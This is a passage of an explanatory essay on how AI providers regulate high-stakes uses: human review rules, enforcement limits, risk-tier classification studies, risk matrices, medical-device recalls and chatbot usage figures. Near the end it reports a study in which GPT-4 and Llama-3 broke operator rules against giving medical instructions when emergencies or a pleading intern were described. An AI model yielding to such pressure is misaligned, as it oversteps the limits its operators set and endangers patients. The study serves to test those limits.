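A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the equipment must go into a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Claude drops. Limits on things like speed, force and dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller independent of the model, so that they work even if nobody notices the model is wrong. If Claude ran an insulin pump, the pump or a separate controller would have to cap the dose, much as UpDoc's fixed rules cap each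 change.

Anthropic also tells these customers to assess what could happen if something goes wrong, how far the harm could spread, and how much control they would keep. It gives them no scale for scoring this assessment and doesn't require them to submit it.

The exclusions narrow both groups. General information is exempt if it isn't tailored to one person's circumstances, so a health website can use Claude to explain how rapid-acting insulin works, but a qualified person must review a dose before the site recommends it for a particular child. Other exempt uses include wellness content, explaining a diagnosis a doctor has already given, internal drafting and summaries, and applying a fixed formula that leaves no room for judgement. Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. Commands that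 a qualified person reviews before a machine executes them are also exempt.

Anthropic's rules, like the AI Act, cover software that ranks job applicants but probably not a tool that only copies CVs into a template. Under the Act, anyone who relies on an exclusion must document the reasoning and register the tool, but Anthropic requires neither. The Dutch hospital's discharge letters would be harder to classify, because summarising a record counts as exempt drafting, while a letter that tells a patient to change a dose is closer to medical advice.

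It is also unclear how the rules apply to the parent at home. The review requirement covers anyone who uses Claude to provide a medical recommendation, with no stated exclusion for people who ask on their own or their family's behalf. The rules make most sense for a business that passes advice on to somebody else. Applied literally to a parent, they would require a clinician to read Claude's reply first, which is unrealistic in the middle of the night.

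### Why a favourable decision needs no review

Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, if the law permits. A customer may let Claude act without review to pay an insurance claim, approve coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, admit someone to a healthcare programme, or grant or continue a public benefit. A partial payment or an approval with conditions doesn't qualify.

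The exemption reflects a judgement that a wrongful denial harms the individual more than a wrongful approval does. If an insurer wrongly refuses an operation, the patient may wait months in pain, whereas a patient loses nothing when the insurer wrongly pays a dental claim. In the earlier letter example, review became worthwhile once an error cost more than €375. By that threshold, a wrongly paid claim of €200 wouldn't justify review but a wrongly refused operation easily would, so reviewing only the refusals would be the better policy even if the model were equally accurate on both.

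Wrongful approvals still cost somebody money. The insurer pays first, and its other customers pay later through higher premiums. Taxpayers pay for public benefits, and when a programme has limited places, the next person in the queue misses out. Recipients can lose out too, since an agency may demand the money back after they have spent it.

The rule requires review where insurers have the least incentive to do it voluntarily. An insurer loses its own money when it pays too much, so it already has a strong reason to check large claims. When it wrongly refuses a claim, most of the loss falls on the patient, and the insurer may gain. The argument is less convincing for public benefits, because the official who runs the system bears neither loss.

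The list of favourable decisions is sensibly short. It leaves out loans, because a wrongly approved loan can ruin the borrower. It also leaves out jobs, university places and flats, where accepting one applicant usually means rejecting another.

### How Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* introduced separate requirements for high-risk uses in 2024, and the company has revised them twice since.

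| | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | Seven broad categories, including automated news | Seven broad categories, including automated news | Eleven areas of recommendation and six physical actions |
| Whose protection triggers review | Consumers, the public, and people about whom someone makes a decision | Consumers, but not businesses dealing with other businesses | Anyone who receives advice or is the subject of a decision |
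| When Anthropic may act | When it learns of a violation | When it learns of a violation | When it suspects one |

The categories in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) covered any product "related to" matters such as legal interpretation, which could have included almost everything a law firm does. A year later, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to business-to-business interactions. That left a gap for software such as a CV ranker, which one business sells to another. No consumer sees the score, but it can keep an applicant from getting a job. The review clause from that period, preserved in the policy archive ConductAtlas, did cover decisions "directly affecting individuals", so it conflicted with the announcement. The 2026 text has no consumer-facing condition and names the ranking of candidates.

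Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications, but at least one loosens the policy. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, notes that automatically generated news is no longer on the high-risk list, so the high-risk rules no longer require human review or a disclosure for it. The new requirements protect identifiable individuals, so they don't cover small harms spread over many readers.

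### Google and Meta

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, has a shorter rule. It bars automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" in high-risk domains, such as employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare, unless a human supervises them. The word "detrimental" excludes favourable decisions, so the rule roughly matches Anthropic's exemption for them, but it does so in every domain, including loans. The rule doesn't require the supervisor to be qualified in the field, or customers to tell the person affected that they used AI.

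Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of models it released in 2025 for anyone to download, bans the unlicensed practice of professions such as medicine and law. It also bans the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology and heavy machinery. Its rule on machinery is stricter than Anthropic's, which allows a model to control a factory press if safeguards are in place. But Meta is far less able to enforce its ban, because a downloaded model runs on the customer's own computers and Meta receives none of the requests.

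### What a provider can see

OpenAI and Anthropic can examine the traffic on their own servers. OpenAI's *Business terms* allow it to use customers' content to enforce its policies, and Anthropic has a team that builds systems to detect violations. When a customer reaches a model through a cloud company, the model's developer may see less, though Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's policy also binds those customers.

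Even with full access to a customer's requests, an AI company couldn't tell whether the customer follows the most important rule, which is to have a person review the output. If an employer sends Claude fifty CVs to rank, the exchange is identical whether a recruiter then reads all fifty or a script rejects the bottom forty. Anthropic could ask for evidence of review, such as a log of how often reviewers changed the ranking, but its policy doesn't require anyone to keep one. OpenAI's business terms make the customer solely responsible for evaluating outputs, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate", though such a clause may not settle who is legally responsible.

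Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversed bans between January and June 2026. For the previous six months, Anthropic had reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The number of bans grew almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. Few banned users appeal, so that share is a poor estimate of how many bans were mistaken. Still, the rise suggests either that faster enforcement also caught more innocent people or that Anthropic reviewed appeals more generously.

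The figures combine bans for fraud, spam, breaches of the terms of service and access from unsupported countries, with no breakdown by rule, so possibly none of the 11.4 million bans was for skipping human review. Anthropic's threat reports don't provide this breakdown either. The patterns Anthropic cites as reasons for the 2026 update are influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, which are all deliberate misuse.

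In one public case, OpenAI suspended a developer after outsiders found a problem with what its product told people. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that FoloToy's talking teddy bear, which ran on an OpenAI model, had told the group's testers where to find knives and how to light matches. The testers could discover this just by buying the toy and talking to it, but a rejected job applicant has no comparable way to find out whether a recruiter read their CV.

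Public evidence doesn't show how often customers comply with AI companies' rules for high-stakes uses. The rules may still do some good, because a hospital's lawyers will read them and a cautious company won't want to breach its supplier's terms. AI companies largely trust other customers to comply.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon, already an Anthropic customer, refused to assure the company that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. The limits Anthropic wanted were narrower than its published policy, which bans weapons development altogether but lets the company agree different terms with governments. Because of this dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security on 27 February 2026,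 according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). This designation can shut a company out of defence contracts. Anthropic promised to help with a smooth transition and told contractors that their other uses of Claude were unaffected.

Anthropic's two limits rest on different arguments. On weapons, the company argued that current models aren't reliable enough to power weapons that choose and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers as well as civilians. An error by such a weapon would be among the most severe possible and irreversible, and by definition nobody would review it first. The limit on surveillance is about rights, so making models more accurate wouldn't resolve the objection.

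The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that a supplier should not dictate operational decisions to the military. The last objection is serious. A vendor knows more about how its model fails, but the armed forces know the mission, the other safeguards and how often tired soldiers make the same mistake. A sound decision depends on the expected loss, which takes both kinds of knowledge to estimate. The armed forces, unlike Anthropic, also answer to elected officials. But a vendor that believes its product will fail in a lethal use has a good reason not to supply it, whatever the customer's authority.

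The courts have split over the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, which is a separate issue from whether Claude is reliable enough to choose a target.

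The majority's reasoning poses a problem for usage policies in general. A provider that can't monitor, restrict or withdraw its model can't enforce any rule about high-stakes use, as Meta's position with Llama shows. OpenAI's November policy still requires national security customers to preserve human judgement over the use of force and prohibits mass domestic surveillance.

The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic requested the rehearing on 13 October. The ruling against the company still stood in mid-November.

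## Can the cost of an error be judged before deployment?

There is a good case that we can judge how harmful an error would be before deployment, because the same harms recur within a field. Wrong doses poisoned patients long before software recommended doses, and the harm is much the same whether the mistake comes from a nurse, a misprinted label or a chatbot. A new tool for an old job mostly adds new causes of familiar harms, and regulators of drugs, aircraft and medical devices have decades of accident records to draw on.

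The judgement can also be rough. In the letter example, the best choice changed only when the loss per error crossed €375 or €1,500. Someone who estimated the loss at €5,000 would still be right not to use the system if the true figure were a third of that. Lawmakers need even less precision to decide which uses call for a proper risk assessment. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's tiers as the result of an abstract assessment by the legislator and the Commission, which still leaves providers and deployers to assess each system's risks.

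Judging risk before deployment works only if different assessors put the same system in the same tier, their scores rise with the risk, and products in higher tiers turn out to be more dangerous. Researchers have tested each of these conditions, but none thoroughly.

### Whether assessors agree

appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, sorted more than 100 business AI systems under the drafts of the Act. Its report, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), put 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in the low-risk tier, and left 40% unclear. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* adds that missing details about some systems contributed to the unclear results, and that the analysis predates the exemptions in Article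 6(3).

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), a later study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, tried to classify 628 German AI start-ups under the final law. A search tool collected 2,451 uses from the companies' websites, five language models voted on the risk tier of each use, and two human reviewers checked the results. Sixty-nine start-ups (11%) could not be classified. Judged by their riskiest use, 25.4% of the rest were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were in neither group.

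In 2021 the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The 25.4% figure does not show that this estimate was wrong, because it counts start-ups rather than applications, and a start-up with nine harmless products and one high-risk one counts as high-risk. The reviewers also ignored the Article 6(3) exemptions, which would have taken some products out of the high-risk category.

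The reviewers could not classify some systems because the risk tier depends on how the customer uses them. Assessors can understand both the law and the product and still not know the tier. For example, one company sells software that predicts how batteries will age, which could be high-risk if a customer relies on it to prevent fires but probably isn't if the customer only wants longer battery life. Shift-planning software may be low-risk when it works from expected customer numbers but high-risk when it works from employees' characteristics.

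The final human labels matched the models' vote for 501 of the 559 start-ups (89.6%), but the reviewers saw the models' label before choosing their own, which may have raised the agreement. Of their 58 changes, 57 moved a start-up to a lower tier and none moved one into the high-risk tier. The study can't show whether this is because the models missed no high-risk companies or because the reviewers tended to accept the models' lower-risk labels.

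*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) found a similar level of agreement on 138 uses that a language model had generated. Human experts and the model chose the same tier for 90% of them. They disagreed on 14 uses that the model rated low-risk but the experts thought they had too little information to rate. Agreement was much weaker on whether the particular risks listed for each use were correct. Groups of three annotators judged this, and their agreement averaged 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, the annotators accepted 93% of the risks, and this kind of statistic can be low when there are few wrong answers to agree on.

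In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an AI system sorted generated scenarios into the Act's risk tiers. It identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of those it labelled high-risk were correctly labelled. It was worse at separating the two lowest tiers, which the Act does not define clearly. Generated scenarios are probably easier to classify than real products, since whoever writes a scenario can state the purpose outright.

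People who have to classify their own products find it harder. For *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave a web questionnaire based on the Act to 78 employees of one large industrial company. Of the 67 who worked without an observer, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those named the question about whether EU product law requires an outside check. In the observed sessions, several people misread the list of banned practices because they thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. Employees whose product had a clear purpose were more confident than those whose product had many functions. Each person classified a different system, so the study doesn't show whether people would classify the same system the same way.

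None of these studies had several qualified assessors independently classify the same real products. The evidence so far suggests that assessors mostly agree when they know what a system is for, and that much of the remaining doubt comes from not knowing its purpose.

### Whether scores follow the risk

Assessors could all agree on a score that misrepresents the risk. Many organisations score risks with a *risk matrix*, a grid of frequency against severity in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008) proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such a grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

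To use invented figures, suppose a hospital calls an error frequent if it happens more than 50 times a year, and severe if it costs more than €500. The hospital rates an error high if it is both frequent and severe, medium if it is only one of these, and low if it is neither.

| Error | Times a year | Loss each time | Rating | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong appointment time | 65 | €100 | Medium | €6,500 |
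| Repeated blood test | 38 | €370 | Low | €14,060 |
| Late follow-up scan | 10 | €650 | Medium | €6,500 |

The repeated blood tests cost more than twice as much as either of the other errors but get the lowest rating. For all three, the number of errors per year is 75 minus a tenth of the loss per error in euros. Among errors that fit this formula, each type rated low costs between €250 and €500 per error and at least €12,500 a year, while every type rated medium costs less than €12,500 a year. A manager who used the ratings to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would therefore be wrong every time, which is worse than choosing at random.

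The proof holds only if severe errors are rarer than mild ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that this is common, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. They tested a risk matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry, using Canadian data in which severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated. With the real data, the matrix ranked every medium risk above every low one. It misranked risks only after they added four hypothetical infections that fitted the same trend. But even when the ranking was correct, the matrix lost much of the information, because the low rating alone covered risks that differed by a factor of a thousand.

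Wide frequency categories can also hide the total harm from small, frequent errors. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a one-ounce spill five times an hour and a ten-pound leak once a week. If the top frequency category is "weekly or more often", both fall into it, and the leak ranks higher because it is bigger. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. A chatbot that makes a minor mistake in millions of conversations poses the same problem.

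Even the arithmetic on the scores can be arbitrary. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) summarises a review of 30 oil industry papers, which found that a ranking can reverse depending on whether high or low scores mean danger. For example, one risk might have the lowest frequency and the highest severity on five-point scales, while another has the second-lowest frequency and middle severity. If 5 is worst, multiplying the scores gives 5 for the first risk and 6 for the second, so the second ranks as bigger. If 1 is worst, the products are 5 and 12, and the first ranks as bigger because a lower number now means more danger.

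Practitioners accept much of this and still use risk matrices. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that no method compares risks perfectly, that a matrix is meant to show which risks need attention and not to allocate the budget, and that most of the flaws matter only when managers use nothing else. Talbot helped build a risk assessment platform, and so has an interest in defending them. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that oil industry practitioners similarly argued that the matrices communicate well despite their flaws. Reidar Bratvold, the critic they were questioning, asked why risk management should aim to be simple.

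Talbot's best advice is to define the risk precisely before scoring it. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean an email sent to the wrong address or a foreign intelligence operation, and no single score fits both. In a hypothetical example, assessors rate a slip on a wet kitchen floor as unlikely until they check the incident records and find more than seven slips over ten years. A new AI system has no such records, so its assessors would have only their first impression.

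In a reply summarised by Vatanpour and colleagues, Levine proposed scales on which each level is a fixed multiple of the one before. The safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 work this way. Such scales make serious misrankings rarer because risks in neighbouring categories differ by a known multiple.

Cox's proof applies directly to grids of frequency and severity. The EU AI Act does not use such grids, but leaving out frequency doesn't avoid the problem. If the hospital sorted its three errors by severity alone, only the late scans would be in the upper tier, even though they cost less than half as much per year as the blood tests. A rough ranking is still good enough to separate insulin advice from film suggestions, where severity differs by many orders of magnitude, but it is much less reliable within a tier or near a boundary.

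### Whether higher tiers did more harm

Medical devices offer the best test, because the FDA has classified them by risk for decades and publishes their recalls. A recall removes or corrects a product that breaks the agency's rules, often because it is defective or dangerous. Recalls measure harm imperfectly, because a company can recall a device that has hurt nobody, and a wrong output that nobody notices leads to no recall.

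Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, followed 28,556 devices, most of them not AI, that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. They compared devices that went through premarket approval, the route for Class III, with those that went through the lighter 510(k) route. At any given time, a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely to have its first recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have its first recall of the most serious kind. Within nine years, 5.8% of devices with premarket approval had such a recall, compared with 0.9% of 510(k) devices.

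The devices that regulators had marked as dangerous caused more problems, even though their makers had to run clinical trials first. This supports the idea that risk can be judged in advance. Part of the gap may come from closer monitoring, because regulators more often require studies of Class III devices after sale and so find more faults.

A tier can correctly pick out the most dangerous products and still leave most of the serious failures outside it. Only 310 of the devices had gone through premarket approval, so most of the gravest recalls concerned the others. Of the 232 devices with such a recall, 216 (93%) had come through the 510(k) route. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* gives a similar, older count. Of 113 of the gravest recalls between 2005 and 2009, 80 concerned devices cleared through 510(k) and eight concerned devices exempt from review.

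For AI devices, risk class can barely be compared with outcomes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 of them and recorded every one as Class II, so the class can't explain why 40 had recalls and the other 651 did not. Reports to the FDA linked 36 of the devices to 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

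In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) looked for other predictors by matching 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, which involved 60 of the devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

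Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied a largely overlapping set of 903 devices, 43 of which had recalls, after a median of 458 days. Companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Much of that gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. The form of the product mattered more, with recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone programs.

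That doesn't make standalone software six times as safe. Hardware has more parts that can break, and Lin and colleagues list recalls for a cracked probe handle and for grease that left marks on brain scans. Developers can also fix a program with an update that isn't counted as a recall, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out such fixes.

The studies disagree about how often people's use of a device is the problem. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by official root cause. Software design accounted for 42% of them and "use error" for only two. Ren and colleagues found reports of usage problems for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, more than for any other type of problem. This may be because manufacturers largely determine the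 root cause, while Ren and colleagues drew on reports from both users and companies. If a clinic uses a program on patients it doesn't suit, the manufacturer may blame the design and the doctor may report a usage problem. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems can arise when a device is used in settings unlike those its maker tested, which is hard to predict from its class.

The AI Act's own tiers have no such record yet, because its high-risk duties do not start until December 2027.

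### Two administrative tools that affected care

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier appointments. The industry estimated that tools like it covered about 200 million people a year in the United States. The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, which looks like a budgeting task even though the predictions affected who received extra care.

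The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one teaching hospital. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The software did not use race, but Black patients had cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so the software scored them as healthier. The researchers estimated that removing the bias would have raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

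An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this, because the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The mistake was to use cost as a stand-in for illness. Anyone could have foreseen how serious it would be for the programme to overlook a sick patient, but measuring how often this happened required access to scores, bills and health records together, which outside researchers rarely get.

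The manufacturer confirmed the result on its own data from 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that also predicted health. That version cut the bias by 84% on their measure. New York's regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, that October. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule against discrimination through software that supports patient care. The rule tells healthcare providers to look for tools that use inputs such as race, but that search might not have found this one. The EU AI Act, also adopted in 2024, classifies software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for healthcare services.

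Speech transcription can produce harmful errors, though it looks even more clerical. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in a little over 1% of the transcripts. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful because they described violence, made false claims about people or falsely appeared to come from an authority. In one case, Whisper added a killing to a speaker's description of a boy about to take an umbrella. Whisper tended to fill silences with text, and inventions were somewhat more common for speakers with aphasia, who pause more.

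The transcripts were made in 2023 from archived research interviews, not medical appointments. But in October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a note-taking tool that Nabla had built on Whisper, and that the tool had transcribed about seven million visits. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in high-risk domains. Nabla said it was aware of the problem and was addressing it. It deleted the original recordings for privacy, so a doctor who doubted a note could not check it against the audio. Nobody has established how many of those notes contained invented text or whether any patient was harmed.

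When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, most of the invented text no longer appeared, and in 2025 OpenAI released newer transcription models that it described as more accurate. The 1% rate is therefore out of date, but the case still shows that the severity of a transcription error depends on what the reader uses the transcript for. A false sentence in meeting notes wastes a little time, while a false sentence about a drug in a patient's record may lead to the wrong prescription.

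### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still change a technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, too much depends on it for change to be easy. For example, oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, and engines and refineries depended on it by the time researchers had measured what it did to children. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

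Leaded fuel also weakens the argument, because some of the harm was foreseeable. Doctors knew that lead was poisonous and objected in the 1920s. They could not have known how many cars there would be or how much lead would reach a child's blood. But this uncertainty was mainly about the scale of the harm, and the authorities could have acted on what they already knew about its severity. If regulators treat the dilemma as proof that nobody can foresee anything, they have an excuse not to ask what harm a technology might do.

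Some software is also easier to change late than petrol was. OpenAI can replace a model on its own servers for every customer at once, and the manufacturer of the care-management software could change what the software predicted without physical changes to hospitals. But other parts of the dilemma remain. Whisper is also available to download, so old copies can go on running for years. A clinic that has dismissed its typists can't easily return to typed notes. Somebody also has to notice an error before anyone can correct it, and the care-management software had been in wide use for years before outsiders measured its effect.

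Collingridge recommended making choices that are easy to reverse and whose mistakes come to light quickly, rather than waiting for better forecasts. For a note-taking tool, that would mean keeping the recording at least until the doctor has checked the note. This would cost little and doesn't require anyone to guess the error rate, although it puts some of the patient's privacy at risk.

### What can be foreseen and what usually cannot

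An assessor can usually foresee how severe the worst plausible error in a named use would be. A doctor can say within minutes what a tenfold overdose of insulin would do to a child, whether anyone could reverse it, who would bear the harm, and whether a caregiver would be likely to notice the mistake. Considering only plausible errors matters here, as it does with the EU's Rule 11, because an assessor who counts every unlucky chain of events will put almost every use in the top tier.

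How often errors will occur is harder to judge before deployment, because people will bring cases that the tests left out. The scale of use depends on sales, price and fashion. Later uses depend on customers who may not exist yet, and Nabla used OpenAI's model in a way that OpenAI had advised against.

Even if an assessor can estimate the cost of a single error, the total harm can remain very uncertain when the error rate and the amount of use are unknown. Suppose a provider knows that an error will cost between €500 and €1,500. It expects between one error in 1,000 uses and one in 20, and between 1,000 and a million uses a year. The expected annual harm is then anywhere from €500 to €75 million. Severity accounts for a factor of three in that range, and frequency and scale together account for a factor of 50,000.

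A provider can therefore use a tier based on severity to decide how careful to be with each use, which is what most of the duties are about. The tier doesn't show how much harm a regulator should expect in total, and it should not be the reason for leaving a use unmonitored. Assigning a tier also requires a named use, which the provider of a battery program or a transcription model that customers can put to many purposes may not be able to supply.

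## How do general-purpose tools end up where errors are costly?

A provider can't assess a use that its customers haven't thought of yet, and customers thought of many high-stakes uses of chatbots only after release. *Function creep* is the gradual spread of a tool into uses for which it wasn't assessed. For example, the US government introduced the Social Security number in 1936 to keep track of workers' earnings. Banks, employers and hospitals later used it to identify people, though it has almost no security for that purpose.

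Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in the job that a system for handling data is properly meant to do, and one that is open to dispute for that reason. Each step looks like more of the same, so nobody objects, but after enough steps the system is doing a different kind of job. Koops also asks why critics call this creep rather than innovation. They use the word to object that people should have debated the change and didn't.

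Chatbots fit the definition awkwardly because they have no single proper activity to depart from. When someone first asks a chatbot about a lump, the software answers as it always does, but more depends on the answer. This change is harder to notice than with a database, where an official has to give new users access.

### How a chatbot takes on riskier work

A dose calculator accepts only specific inputs, such as weight and blood sugar, but a chatbot accepts anything, so a new use is easy to try and needs no one's approval. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) notes that health questions often come up in the middle of other conversations, such as when someone looking for recipes mentions a food allergy. The possible harm from an error can then rise within one conversation from a spoiled dinner to a fatal allergic reaction, although neither the user nor OpenAI decided at that moment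 to use AI for anything medical.

People then come to rely on the tool after small successes. Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in fifty wrong. Someone who asks it thirty questions has a 55% chance of getting no wrong answers, and a higher chance of noticing none. By the rule of three, thirty good answers show only that the error rate is probably below 10%. The early questions also tend to be easy, so they reveal little about how the chatbot handles hard ones.

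Staff often start using a tool before their employer has approved it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. About two-thirds of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without checking it, and almost half said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's rules. The answers don't show how much was at stake, but employees have a clear incentive to take these risks because they save time, while a client or patient may suffer most of the harm from a mistake.

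Even a court can fail to control which tools its staff use. In 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision that contained made-up quotations. An intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against the policy of the judge's chambers.

Developers also build general-purpose models into products for particular fields. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) describes health applications built on language models, some already on sale, that advise clinicians and the public, make diagnoses or take notes. Nabla's note-taking tool reached clinicians this way. Each company involved can assume that another has assessed the model for that use, and the clinic may not know which model it is relying on.

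### How many people use chatbots this way

The best figures on volume come from providers, which can count conversations in their own logs. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) reported that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July, the company's figure was more than 300 million. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages relate to healthcare. These figures cover everything from workout plans to chest pain, and they don't show how many answers were wrong or how many people acted on them. Still, if only one in 10,000 of those 300 million people followed dangerous advice, that would be 30,000 people a week.

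Emotional support takes up a smaller share of use. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified about 1.1 million consumer conversations and put 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by mid-2025, so that share would be roughly 50 million. Anthropic (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involved emotional support, advice or companionship. Even a tiny share can include many people in serious trouble. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

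Legal and financial advice is harder to count. Chatterji and colleagues had no separate category for either, so they counted a question about an eviction notice with other requests for information or guidance. Health insurance is an exception. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports nearly two million messages a week about it. Some only compare plans, but others concern claims, where a mistake could cost a patient thousands of dollars.

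Providers can't link some users' conversations to a profession or a vote, but surveys can reach those users. OpenAI's *Keeping patients first* cites an American Medical Association survey in which more than four in five US physicians reported using AI for at least one purpose in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. These figures include administrative work and hospital-approved tools, so they don't measure function creep or how many doctors let a chatbot influence a diagnosis.

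A large part of the electorate can use AI for election information at least once, even if such use is a tiny share of chatbot traffic. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Anthropic found that requests for whom or what to vote for made up only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. The survey counted anyone who had ever looked up election information with any AI tool, while Anthropic counted a narrower request to one chatbot in one week.

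### Whether instructions can keep a model out

A hospital or developer might try to prevent function creep by telling the model what not to do. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested this with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 from May and October 2024. The researchers told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. It could therefore support a health professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. A specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

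The researchers wrote scenarios for five specialties. In each, they first asked for advice on preventive care, then described an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as an intern who didn't know what to do and pleaded with the model. They ran every scenario five times, producing 25 answers per model to each kind of request. They then repeated the experiment with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions. The table gives the share of final answers that amounted to device-like advice.

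| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Both models followed the rules when little was at stake, although Llama-3 began to break them in four preventive care answers before replacing the text with a refusal. GPT-4 broke them every time in emergencies. Adding the examples made no overall difference in emergencies and made Llama-3 much worse when the intern pleaded.

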